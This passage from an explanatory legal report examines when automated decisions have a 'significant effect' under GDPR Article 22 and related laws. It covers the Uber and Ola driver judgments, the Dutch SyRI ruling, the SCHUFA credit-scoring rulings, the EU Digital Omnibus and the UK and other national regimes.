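Fraud scores also met the test. Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for its drivers and kept profiles of their earnings, and the court ordered it to explain how it used both in automated decisions. A score has no effect on a driver by itself, so much depends on how the company uses it. If a high score leads to less work, the effect resembles that of Uber's ride allocation. Driver ratings, which also met the test, likewise do no harm until the company attaches a consequence to them.

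Deactivation was the clearest case. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers, three from the UK and one from Portugal, after accusing them of fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, records that they could no longer work through Uber and lost significant income. Uber's notices also told them they had breached their contracts. Deactivation on that ground arguably has a legal effect as well, since the driver can no longer use a service the contract provides.

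Uber replied, according to TaxiPoint, that the rulings concerned only a few drivers and that people had reviewed the decisions. The court had already rejected the second point, finding that human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber then failed to comply fully. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), it had to pay 584,000 euros in penalties that October, plus 4,000 euros for each further day.

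The three judgments come from one national court, so courts elsewhere need not follow them. The court did not rule on fines or on whether Uber could lawfully use the systems. But the judgments are among the most detailed on when an effect is significant, and the regulator that fined Uber in 2026 took a similar view of lost income.

### A fraud report that took nothing away

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (from the Dutch for "system risk indication") to look for people who might be committing welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reconstructs how it worked from the legislative history, because the government kept the risk model and algorithm secret.

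Agencies such as the tax authority, municipalities and the police supplied personal data to a foundation, the Information Bureau. The bureau replaced names with codes, combined the data and compared them with a list of risk indicators. One published example was a person whose bank balance rose sharply within a year, which could mean that they were hiding assets. Another was a couple who lived together but had registered at different addresses, because people who live apart can claim more. The bureau then restored the identities in the suspicious cases and sent those files to the Ministry of Social Affairs for further examination. Anyone still under suspicion after that became the subject of a risk report, a notice to the agencies that the person was worth investigating.

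Six organisations, joined by two well-known writers, sued the state. They argued that a risk report was a decision with a legal effect, or at least a significant one, and that Article 22 prohibited it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague partly agreed. According to Biber, it held that a risk report had a significant effect on the private life of the person concerned but no legal effect.

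The report had no legal effect because it did not itself change the person's benefits or taxes. An official would have to investigate and make a further decision before any right changed. But the person had become a suspect, and several public bodies might now start examining their finances and living arrangements.

The ruling is of limited use as an authority on Article 22. The court expressly left open whether SyRI met the GDPR's definition of automated decision-making. It struck down the SyRI legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, mainly because the legislation did not reveal enough about how the system worked. A significant effect on private life is also not quite the same as an effect similar in seriousness to a legal one. The judgment supports the idea that putting someone under suspicion can be serious enough, but it does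 not prove that every fraud alert is.

An AI that oversees other AI systems might flag an employee's account as a possible security threat because of what the employee's AI agent did. The flag doesn't take away any rights, but it may lead to an investigation of the employee.

### The UK regulator's draft guidance

Since the 2025 reform, UK law has used the term "significant decision" for a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on the data subject. The threshold is the same in substance as the EU's. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, explains the threshold in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ADM means automated decision-making). It updated the text on 31 March 2026, but the page was still labelled "draft" in June, so it is worth checking for a final version before relying on it.

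The ICO lists areas of life in which an effect may be significant. Most, such as money, work, health and education, are familiar from WP251. The list also includes housing, essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. Under reputation, it mentions automated scores that influence trust ratings or professional standing. A decision in one of these areas only "may" be significant, so a company can use the list to identify decisions to check, but not to determine how large an effect must be.

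The examples are more helpful on how large an effect must be. A video service's recommendations influence what people watch, but typically not enough to count. Software that sets a factory worker's pay for each shift by predicting productivity does count, which fits the Amsterdam court's treatment of Uber's prices. Automatically freezing a bank account for suspected fraud can also be significant, since it affects the person's finances and may cause other problems.

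The same decision can be minor for one person and serious for another. If a company cannot tell in advance whom a decision will seriously affect, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everybody. This is demanding for a company with millions of customers, and it may push some to collect more personal data to identify the serious cases, which would be a poor result for a data-protection rule.

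### Advertisements and personalised prices

Targeted advertising is usually below the threshold. The Working Party's example is an advertisement for a mainstream fashion shop that software shows to women aged 25 to 35 in the Brussels region. The women can ignore it without consequence.

Whether targeted advertising has a similarly significant effect can depend on how intrusive the tracking is, what people expect, and how the advertisement reaches them. The clearest problem is advertising that exploits a known weakness. If a company knows that someone is in financial difficulty and repeatedly shows them high-interest loans, they may sign up and sink further into debt. Although the person chose the loan, WP251 includes effects on people's choices, and the company selected this person because they were likely to choose badly. Similarly, the ICO considers an online game likely to have a significant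 effect if it profiles children as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing.

Whether a personalised price has a significant effect depends more on the amount. Under WP251, a price can qualify if it is so high that it effectively bars someone from a product. For a young driver, a quote of 6,000 euros to insure a car worth 3,000 is in practice a refusal. A traveller who pays four euros more than the next person for the same hotel room still gets the room. For prices between these extremes, the importance of the product should matter, because people can give up a hotel more easily than the insurance they need to drive to work.

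The Italian fine for a car-sharing company's personalised rates, which Italy's Supreme Court confirmed in November 2021, is little help in deciding whether such prices always meet the GDPR's threshold, because the regulator applied the older Italian law. As Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna summarise its reasoning, the regulator found that the company processed personal data, that the processing was solely automated, and that its aim was to define people's profiles or analyse their habits. None of these findings concerns how much the prices affected anyone.

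### Suspensions that end quickly

WP251 mentions prolonged or permanent effects, which might suggest that a short suspension does not count as significant. The Amsterdam District Court reasoned that way in 2021, after Uber's software had blocked drivers' access to the app following a fraud signal. The court held that this first automatic step was not significant because it had no lasting effect.

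When it fined Uber in 2026, the Dutch data protection authority came to the opposite conclusion because, as the CNIL explains, drivers cannot earn while their accounts are blocked. This seems the better reading because duration is only one of the factors, and the Working Party joined them with "or", so a short effect can qualify if it is severe enough.

How severely a temporary suspension affects someone depends on what they need in the meantime. A two-day freeze on a bank account may be a nuisance mid-month and a serious problem when the rent is due. A driver with savings can wait out a three-day suspension more easily than one who lives from week to week. WP251 sets no minimum duration, and when software imposes a suspension, the controller often does not know how long it will last. If the suspension ends only after someone has reviewed it, its length depends on how many reviewers the company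 employs.

The same considerations apply when an automated monitor pauses a tool that someone uses for work. A programmer whose coding agent stops for a minute loses only that minute, but a freelancer who cannot reach their account or files for a week may miss a deadline and lose a client.

### Small effects on a great many people

The Amsterdam court added up small effects on one driver. That approach doesn't extend easily to small effects on different people, because Article 22 refers to a decision that affects "him or her". Suppose an app uses personal data to add 30 cents to the fee of each of a million customers. The company gains 300,000 euros, but each customer loses only 30 cents, so none of them has a good claim under Article 22. If the app charges the same person the extra 30 cents ten times a day, that person loses over 1,000 euros a year and has a much stronger claim.

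Totals can still be useful evidence, because among a million people some will be unusually vulnerable, and a small charge or a misleading offer may seriously affect them. Those customers could rely on Article 22 even if most others could not.

When an effect is too small for Article 22, the rest of the GDPR still applies, including its requirements for a lawful reason to process personal data, fairness, and openness with the people concerned. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna describe cases in France and Sweden in which schools used facial recognition to control entry or record attendance. The authorities and courts found this unlawful under other provisions without examining whether Article 22 applied.

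### Questions for judging an effect

Someone who needs to judge a particular decision can work through these questions in order:

1. Does the decision create, change or end a right, a duty or a legal status, including under a contract? If so, it has a legal effect, and the remaining questions matter only if the change is trivial.
2. What does the person lose or fail to get, and how easily could they get it elsewhere?
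3. How long will the effect last, and can the person earn, study or pay their bills in the meantime?
4. Does the same system keep making decisions about this person? If so, what do the effects add up to over a year?
5. Could the decision be much worse for some of the people it affects, such as children or people in debt?
6. Is the result about as serious as an automatic refusal of credit or a job application? If the comparison seems far-fetched, the decision probably falls outside Article 22.

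## When are such decisions allowed, and how do countries differ?

Since the SCHUFA judgment, an EU company whose software makes serious decisions about people by itself must qualify for an exception in Article 22(2) of the GDPR. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Legislators elsewhere mostly let companies automate such decisions, as long as people can find out about it and ask for an explanation or a review, or refuse. Over the past year, the EU has debated whether to make its contract exception easier to use.

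### Contract, law or consent

The contract exception covers a decision that is necessary to enter into a contract with the person or to perform one. Almost any company can argue that automation is faster and cheaper, so the scope of the exception depends heavily on how strictly "necessary" is read. The data protection authorities read it strictly. Under their WP251 guidelines, automation is not necessary if the controller could reach the same goal effectively in a way that intrudes less on people's privacy. The exception may cover, for example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot find suitable candidates until software has sifted out the irrelevant ones.

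A recruiter who spends five minutes on each application needs about 33 hours to read 400, so an employer with that many applicants would struggle to call automatic rejection necessary. Reading 40,000 would take more than 3,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work. The guidelines don't set a threshold between these extremes. A critic could argue that the employer should hire more recruiters, but if that argument always succeeded, the exception would rarely apply, because a person could make almost any decision that software makes.

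An EU or national law can also authorise solely automated decisions, provided it protects the people concerned. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion. Member states have used this option in different ways:

- Dutch law allows automated decisions that a legal duty or public task makes necessary, but not if they rely on profiling. A standard fine for a speed that a camera measured can qualify. A prediction that someone is likely to commit fraud cannot.
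- In Germany, an insurer may settle a claim automatically if it gives the customer what they asked for.
- French law lets public bodies automate individual decisions if they understand the algorithm well enough to explain it in detail. A machine alone may not rule on an administrative appeal.

A law that authorises such decisions must itself meet EU standards. In the SCHUFA case, the only law that might have authorised the decision was section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which covers scoring. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 qualified, but noted that court's serious doubts. The CJEU also held that suitable safeguards include sound statistical methods and measures to correct errors and prevent discrimination.

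Explicit consent means the person clearly states that they agree to this particular use of their data. Under the GDPR, consent must be free and informed, and as easy to withdraw as to give. It is a weak basis when the person has little real choice, as when a job applicant must accept automated screening or give up on the job. A company that relies on consent therefore usually needs a human to decide the cases of people who refuse or change their minds.

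### Sensitive data

The GDPR gives extra protection to genetic data, biometric data that identify someone, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership. A solely automated decision may use such data only with the person's explicit consent, or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards. A decision that is necessary for a contract still needs one of these two grounds.

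This rule can apply to a company that never asked for sensitive data. Suppose a lender's software reads an applicant's bank statements, which list payments to a cancer clinic and a trade union. In 2022 the CJEU held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that data count as sensitive if they indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. By the same logic, the clinic payments reveal something about the applicant's health. The lender would have to remove such payments before the software decides, or obtain explicit consent. An overseeing AI that reads a user's whole conversation with an agent will also come across such data, but Article 22 applies there only if the AI's verdict seriously affects a person.

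### What the person can ask for

If a controller relies on a contract or on consent, it must give the person at least the right to have a human step in, to express their point of view, and to contest the decision. If it relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

Under WP251, the human who steps in should look at all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has added. For someone whose loan application failed because the software confused them with someone else with the same name, that added information may matter most.

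Timing is a weakness because nothing in Article 22 suspends a decision while someone reviews it. The GDPR requires controllers to respond to a request "without undue delay" and within a month, which they can extend by two months if requests are complex or numerous. In that time, a mortgage applicant may lose the house, and a driver who cannot work will miss several weeks of income.

The preamble adds that such decisions should not concern children. The authorities do not treat this as an absolute ban, but they advise controllers, as a general rule, not to use the exceptions to justify such decisions about children.

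### What an explanation must contain

It is hard to contest a decision without knowing how it was made. In its February 2025 ruling on CK's refused phone contract, the CJEU explained what the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15(1)(h) requires.

The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data to reach the result. A general brochure about credit scoring would fail because it doesn't concern what happened to this person. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would also fail because most people could not use either. The judges suggested that a controller might show how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. According to *Neues Schufa-Urteil stärkt Schuldner* (2026), an article on the German welfare-advice site gegen-hartz.de, such an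 explanation can make a score easier to understand than a column of figures does.

Companies often reply that an explanation would give away their trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that believes this must hand the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access if it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

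This was a large change for German credit agencies. In 2014 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, had held under the old law that the score formula, the weights of its elements and the way the agency formed comparison groups were trade secrets, which took priority over the consumer's interest in transparency. Blasek (2025) describes the result as "black box" scoring, which prevented people from using their Article 22 safeguards effectively.

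### The German SCHUFA rulings of October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice returned to the subject in four cases on 21 October 2026. Four people had asked SCHUFA in 2023 how it calculated their scores. Each received a letter with a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months, a rating for each type of data, and a "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The types of data included past payment defaults, credit applications in the past year, volume of credit and length of credit history. The letters did not explain how much each type counted.

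In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including the weights. SCHUFA appealed and won all four cases for now, because the Dresden judges had not first established that another company's decision about the person depended heavily on the score. Unless it did, Article 22 does not cover the score and the person has no right to this explanation. The Dresden court must hear the cases again and settle that question.

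But the federal judges also made it easier for consumers to prove that a score was decisive. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* (2026), a consumer only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company turned them down at around the same time, for instance for a loan or a flat. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, though SCHUFA can rebut this. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof. A regional court in Bayreuth had been more generous to consumers, presuming in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025) that the score had a decisive influence wherever a company paid for the agency's services.

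The presumption seems fair, because an applicant cannot see how a bank makes its decisions. It also affects lenders like Birch in the earlier example, which buys scores but often overrides them. If Birch refused someone, the presumption would favor that person at first, and the credit agency would then need evidence from Birch that its employees weigh other factors. Credit agencies may start asking their customers for such records.

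If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling its method a business secret. A simplified example shows why the weights matter. Suppose an agency rates a person out of 100 on four types of data:

| Type of data | Rating | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 90 | 40% | 36 |
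| Recent credit applications | 40 | 25% | 10 |
| Volume of credit | 70 | 20% | 14 |
| Length of credit history | 60 | 15% | 9 |
| **Score** | | | **69** |

Someone who sees only the ratings knows that their recent credit applications are the weak spot, but not how much this affected their score. With the weights, they can work out that a rating of 80 there would have raised the score to 79. If recent applications counted for only 5%, the same improvement would have added two points. Real scoring models are more complicated, and an agency may have to describe the weights approximately, but a person needs at least approximate weights to decide whether a complaint is worth making.

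Both sides could claim some success. Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026) reports that SCHUFA welcomed the ruling as confirming its practice on central points. But the judges found that SCHUFA's 2023 letters would not have been good enough. They doubted that the right to an explanation covers the base score. That makes sense, because lenders don't receive that score and so can't base a refusal on it. The claimants must also reword two requests that the judges found too vague.

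Proving a refusal may soon matter less in Germany. According to Reuters, a law due to take effect there on 20 November 2026 will oblige SCHUFA to explain its calculations transparently, whether or not the person has suffered a disadvantage. The federal judges had to apply the older rules.

### The Digital Omnibus and the word "necessary"

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22 of the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft by the member states dated 20 February, reproduces the Commission's proposed wording.

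The Commission replaced the phrase about a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that a serious decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. It also added to the contract exception that a decision can be necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Under a recital in the preamble, the fact that a human could also take the decision would not prevent the controller from automating it. If several automated tools were equally effective, the controller should use the least intrusive one.

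This would change the outcome for the employer with 400 applicants. Today the employer has to explain why a recruiter could not read the applications. Under the Commission's text it would not have to, because it would only compare its software with other software. It would still have to show that selecting someone is necessary for the employment contract, which is easy.

The Commission's stated reason was legal certainty, which is a reasonable concern. On the strictest reading of the current text, a bank that offers loans in two minutes cannot use the contract exception, even though its customers chose it for the speed and could still ask for a human review afterwards. The words "only where" also make it clearer than the current text does that Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted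 to move away from the general ban. The rule would still seem to be a ban in form, but AK Europa seems right about the likely effect, because an exception that nearly every contract satisfies leaves little of the ban.

Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy officer at the digital rights network EDRi, objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026) that if necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, automation can become lawful simply because the business model depends on it. A lender that employs no loan officers would then satisfy the test more easily than one that does. In a position paper, EDRi (2026) warned that automated decisions could become the default for jobs, credit and services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. How likely this is depends on whether controllers take the right to a human review seriously, and Uber's record in Amsterdam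 is not encouraging.

The Council, which represents the member states, first removed the change and then restored part of it. Its February draft, written under Cyprus's presidency, deleted both the new Article 22 and the recital, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) explains. EDRi welcomed the deletions and asked negotiators not to reopen the matter.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, again begins Article 22 with the person's "right not to be subject to" such a decision, the wording that the CJEU interpreted as a prohibition in the SCHUFA case. The draft lists the three exceptions in the same paragraph and keeps the safeguards and the rule on sensitive data. But the recital again includes the provisions that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could take it, and must choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated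 tools. A court that followed the recital could therefore reach much the same result as under the Commission's text, despite the restored wording.

People who wanted a bolder reform disliked this way of drafting. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (June 2026) complained that the Council "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and so leaves more power to the regulators whose strict interpretations had prompted the reform. The complaint was about the Omnibus as a whole, but it applies to Article 22. A company would prefer to have the permission in the article itself, because a recital cannot override the article.

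Ireland took over the presidency in July and produced further drafts on 3 September and 2 October, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), which tracks a separate clause on AI. On 21 October the member states agreed their negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it as a way to streamline the rules on data, privacy and cyber reporting. The mandate may not repeat the May wording of Article 22 or its recital, because earlier drafts changed often, so a company planning to rely on the contract exception would need to check the document itself.

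The mandate is not law. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) lists Germany among its supporters.

The European Parliament has not yet voted on its position. Rudl expects a vote in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that. By October, members of the Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package. *Ranking* (2026), by the Austrian campaign group noyb, analysed these amendments. According to The Paypers, most members of the centre-right European People's Party lean towards looser rules, while the centre-left wants to keep the present ones. Until the institutions agree, the current Article 22 applies, including the strict reading of "necessary" in WP251.

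### The UK's change of default

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the British version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines "solely" and "significant decision", as described earlier. Most solely automated decisions are now allowed without a special exception. A company still needs a lawful ground for processing the data, as it does for any other processing, but its own legitimate interests can be enough.

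In return, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision made solely by automated systems. The controller must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Most of these safeguards match the EU's. A British lender can refuse loans automatically without showing that this is necessary, but a refused applicant can still demand that a person look at the case.

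Article 22B still bans significant decisions made solely by machines on the basis of sensitive data, with two exceptions. The first is where the person has explicitly consented to the processing. The second is where the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and there is also a substantial public interest.

The same article also bars a controller from taking significant decisions by machine alone if it relies on "recognised legitimate interests". The 2025 reform introduced this list of purposes, such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, for which a controller no longer has to weigh its interests against the person's. A bank that wants software to freeze accounts automatically on suspicion of fraud therefore needs a different lawful ground and has to do the weighing.

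Article 22D lets the government make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which effects are similarly significant. Ministers could use this power to clarify which decisions the rules cover, a question the EU leaves to its courts, or to change the rules' scope substantially without a new act.

### Police and prosecutors

A separate EU directive, Directive 2016/680, covers the police and criminal justice. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides at least the right to human intervention. There are no exceptions for contracts or consent. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

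The UK has relaxed its rules here too, in sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018. Police forces may now take significant decisions by machine alone if they provide safeguards similar to those in Article 22C. For sensitive data, they also need the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. Only decisions with adverse effects count as significant, so these rules don't cover an automatic decision to close a case in someone's favour.

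The police can also skip the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Skipping them is sensible when telling a suspect about a decision would ruin an inquiry, but it means the people with most at stake may not learn that a machine made a decision about them.

### How the laws compare

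The table sets out the main provisions. "Ban" means the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, and "permission" means it is lawful if the organisation meets certain duties.

| Law | Trigger | Threshold | Who is protected | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Decision with no meaningful human involvement | Legal or similarly significant effect | Data subjects | Ban with three exceptions |
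| EU: Directive 2016/680, Article 11 (police) | Same | Adverse legal effect, or a significant effect | Data subjects | Ban unless a law authorises the decision |
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Same | Legal or similarly significant effect | Data subjects | Permission with safeguards; ban with exceptions for sensitive data |
| UK: Data Protection Act 2018, sections 50A to 50D (police) | Same | Adverse legal or similarly significant adverse effect | Data subjects | Permission with safeguards; ban with exceptions for sensitive data |
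| California: privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Giving or denying financial services, housing, education, work or pay, or health care | California residents, including workers | Permission with notice, opt-out and access to an explanation |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences a decision | Consequential decisions in listed areas, such as jobs, housing, lending and health care | Colorado residents | Permission with notice, an explanation and human review |
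| Quebec: private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | Decision based exclusively on automated processing | None | The person concerned | Permission with notice, reasons on request and a chance to be heard |
| Brazil: data protection law (LGPD), Article 20 | Decision based solely on automated processing | Affects the person's interests | Natural persons | Permission with a right to review |
| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decision-making | Major influence on the person's rights and interests | Individuals | Permission with a right to an explanation and to refuse solely automated decisions |
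| South Korea: Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | Decision by a completely automated system, including AI | Significant effect on rights or duties | Data subjects | Permission with a right to refuse or to an explanation |
| Council of Europe: Convention 108+, Article 9 | Solely automated decision that ignores the person's views | Significantly affects the person | Every individual | Right not to be subject to it, unless a law authorises it |

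To see how countries differ, suppose software rejects a job applicant without using sensitive data, and nobody at the company reads the application.

In the EU, a fully automated job rejection is unlawful unless the employer can rely on an exception. In the UK, it is lawful if the employer tells the applicant and allows a challenge. In Quebec, the employer must tell the applicant, no later than when it announces the rejection, that a machine made the decision. If the applicant asks, the employer must also give the main reasons and the personal information it used. The applicant must be able to put their case to a member of staff who can review the decision. Quebec's duties apply however minor the decision, so they would also cover automatically refusing a ten-dollar refund.

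In California the employer must notify applicants before it uses the tool. Applicants could normally opt out, but the regulations make an exception for hiring if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Businesses can also avoid the opt-out for other decisions by offering an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the result. Companies that already use such tools for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

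The California regulators define human involvement much as WP251 does, and they expressly require the person to know how to interpret the output. The rules therefore cover a business whose staff simply accept the software's ranking.

Colorado's legislature went furthest in regulating decisions that are only partly automated. In 2024 it passed an AI act with broad duties to prevent discrimination, then postponed its start to June 2026. In May 2026, before the act took effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that materially influences a decision, even if a human makes the final choice. The credit agency's argument in the SCHUFA case, that its score only prepared a bank employee's decision, would be weak under this law. Legislators could cover so many decisions because the law imposes duties and doesn't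 ban the decisions.

In Brazil the applicant can ask for a review and for clear information about the criteria, subject to trade secrets. If the company withholds that information as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The 2018 law guaranteed a review by a human, but lawmakers removed that requirement in 2019, and the president vetoed an attempt to restore part of it. A company can therefore argue that a second program may carry out the review.

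Chinese law gives the applicant a right to an explanation and a right to refuse a decision made only by automated means. The same article forbids unreasonable differences between customers in prices and other terms of trade, however small the effect. South Korea's law looks similar, but the right to refuse does not apply if the company processes the data on the basis of consent, a specific law or a contract. Since an employer will often have one of these grounds, a Korean applicant may be left with a right to an explanation.

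Under this exclusion, a South Korean company that has a person's consent or a contract with them can ignore their refusal of an automated decision, though it must still explain the decision. In the EU, consent or a contract allows a company to automate the decision, but the person still gets a human review.

Convention 108+ is the Council of Europe's data protection treaty as amended by a 2018 protocol. It gives everyone the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them "without having his or her views taken into consideration". A state could satisfy this by letting people comment, without banning such decisions, so both the EU's approach and the UK's fit within it. The protocol needs 38 ratifications to take effect and had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

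Nearly all of these laws protect only human beings, and several cover only residents or people dealing with certain businesses. South Africa's law, however, also protects companies.

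## Must the decision be about an identifiable person?

In the EU, a company cannot use Article 22 to challenge a loan refusal by software, however serious the effects. The article protects "the data subject" against decisions with effects "concerning him or her", and a data subject must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Under Recital 14, the regulation does not cover data about legal persons, including a company's name, legal form and contact details.

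The exclusion of companies reflects the origins of data protection. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Protection of personal data* (2024), a digest of the court's case law, describes the right to data protection as closely connected with respect for private and family life, which companies do not have in the ordinary sense. Some other laws do protect companies against automated decisions. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act does so for certain decisions by online platforms.

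### Sole traders and one-person companies

The line between people and companies is much less clear for a small business than for a supermarket chain. Suppose Ana and Ben each run a bakery, and each applies to the same bank for a loan of 20,000 euros. Ana is a sole trader, so the law does not separate her from her business, and its debts are hers. Ben runs his bakery through a limited company, and he is its only shareholder and only worker. The bank's software refuses both applications, and nobody at the bank reads them.

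Ana is a data subject, so Article 22 covers this refusal just as it would cover the refusal of a personal loan. In Ben's case the applicant is the company, which recital 14 excludes, even though Ben loses about as much as Ana does.

Ben can still argue that the decision was about him. A bank that lends to a tiny company usually looks at its owner, so the software may have refused the loan because he once missed payments on a car. That information is about him, and the refusal threatens his livelihood. The bank would answer that Ben chose a company to keep its debts apart from his own, and cannot ignore the separation when it becomes inconvenient. Ben's argument seems better if the software evaluated him, and weak if it looked only at the company's accounts. Neither the SCHUFA case nor the dispute over CK's phone contract settles the point, because both concerned people who had applied in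 their own names.

The CJEU has sometimes looked behind a business name. In 2010 it considered EU rules that made authorities publish online who received farm subsidies and how much. One claimant was a partnership called Volker und Markus Schecke. The court accepted that a legal person can rely on the right to data protection so far as its official name identifies human beings, as this one did, but it struck down the publication rules only for natural persons. The case is limited help to Ben because it concerned the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and recital 14, which came later, excludes a legal person's name without any such qualification. The case does not help him at all if his company has a name like Sunrise Bakery Ltd, which identifies no one.

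### When information relates to a person

The GDPR governs only personal data, so whether Article 22 applies also depends on what information the software processed. Information is personal if it relates to an identifiable person.

The leading case on "relates to" concerns Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed an exam and asked the institute that had set it for his script. The institute refused because it thought the script contained no personal data, but the CJEU disagreed in December 2017. According to Mondaq's *ECJ examination answers are personal data*, the test is whether information "by reason of its content, purpose or effect, is linked to a particular person".

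Nowak's script related to him on all three grounds. Its content showed how much he knew and, to some extent, how he thought. The institute collected the answers to judge his abilities. Their use could also affect him, because a fail reduced his chance of entering the profession. The examiner's comments related to Nowak for similar reasons, and also to the examiner, since the same information can be about two people. The exam questions were not Nowak's personal data.

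The word "or" in the test means that one link to a person is enough, so a record about a machine can become personal data without changing. For example, a maintenance log might record that a lift stopped for four minutes on the third floor. Its content is about the lift, but if the building manager uses the log to check whether the technician did a good job, it also relates to the technician through its purpose. If software cuts the technician's bonus after every stoppage, the log relates to the technician through its effect as well.

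*The law of everything* (Purtova, 2018) argued that this breadth could soon make data protection law apply to everything, because in "smart" environments almost any information is likely to relate to somebody in purpose or effect. The lift shows how easily that can happen. But the consequences for Article 22 are smaller than the title suggests, because the article also requires a decision with serious effects, and a log that nobody uses to judge or pay anyone will not lead to one.

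### When someone is identifiable

A person can be identifiable without a name. Under the GDPR, this depends on all the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, including singling them out. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on factors such as cost, time and available technology.

The information needed to identify someone may also be spread across several organisations. German federal websites stored their visitors' internet addresses and the time of each visit to defend against attacks. The operator could not tell who the visitors were, but the visitors' internet providers could. In 2016, in a case brought by a visitor called Breyer, the CJEU held that the addresses were personal data for the operator if it had legal means of obtaining the provider's information.

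The same data can therefore be personal for one holder and not for another, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, intervened at the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017 and then asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The Board gave each comment a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Only the Board could match a code to a name. Replacing names with codes in this way is called pseudonymisation.

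The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces data protection in the EU's own institutions, received five complaints that the Board had not told people their comments would go to Deloitte. The Supervisor argued that coded data are personal data for everyone as long as somebody holds the key.

The judges rejected that view. Because the comments expressed personal opinions, no further analysis was needed to find that they related to their authors. They remained personal data for the Board, which held the key to the coding. For Deloitte they might not be personal data, provided that Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in some other way, such as by comparing the comments with other data. A risk of identification is too small to count if identification is prohibited by law or would take disproportionate time, money and work.

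Whether Deloitte met those conditions remained open, and the case went back to the EU's General Court. But even if Deloitte could not identify the people who had commented, the Board had to tell them who would receive their data, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and at that point it knew who they were. The case was decided under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which the courts interpret in the same way as the GDPR.

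A company can make a decision about someone it cannot name. Suppose a bank sends a fraud-detection firm card transactions under random codes. The firm's software returns "block" for customer 7Q31, and the bank's software blocks the card. If the firm cannot find out who 7Q31 is, the transactions may not be personal data for the firm. But its result goes to the bank, which knows whose card it is.

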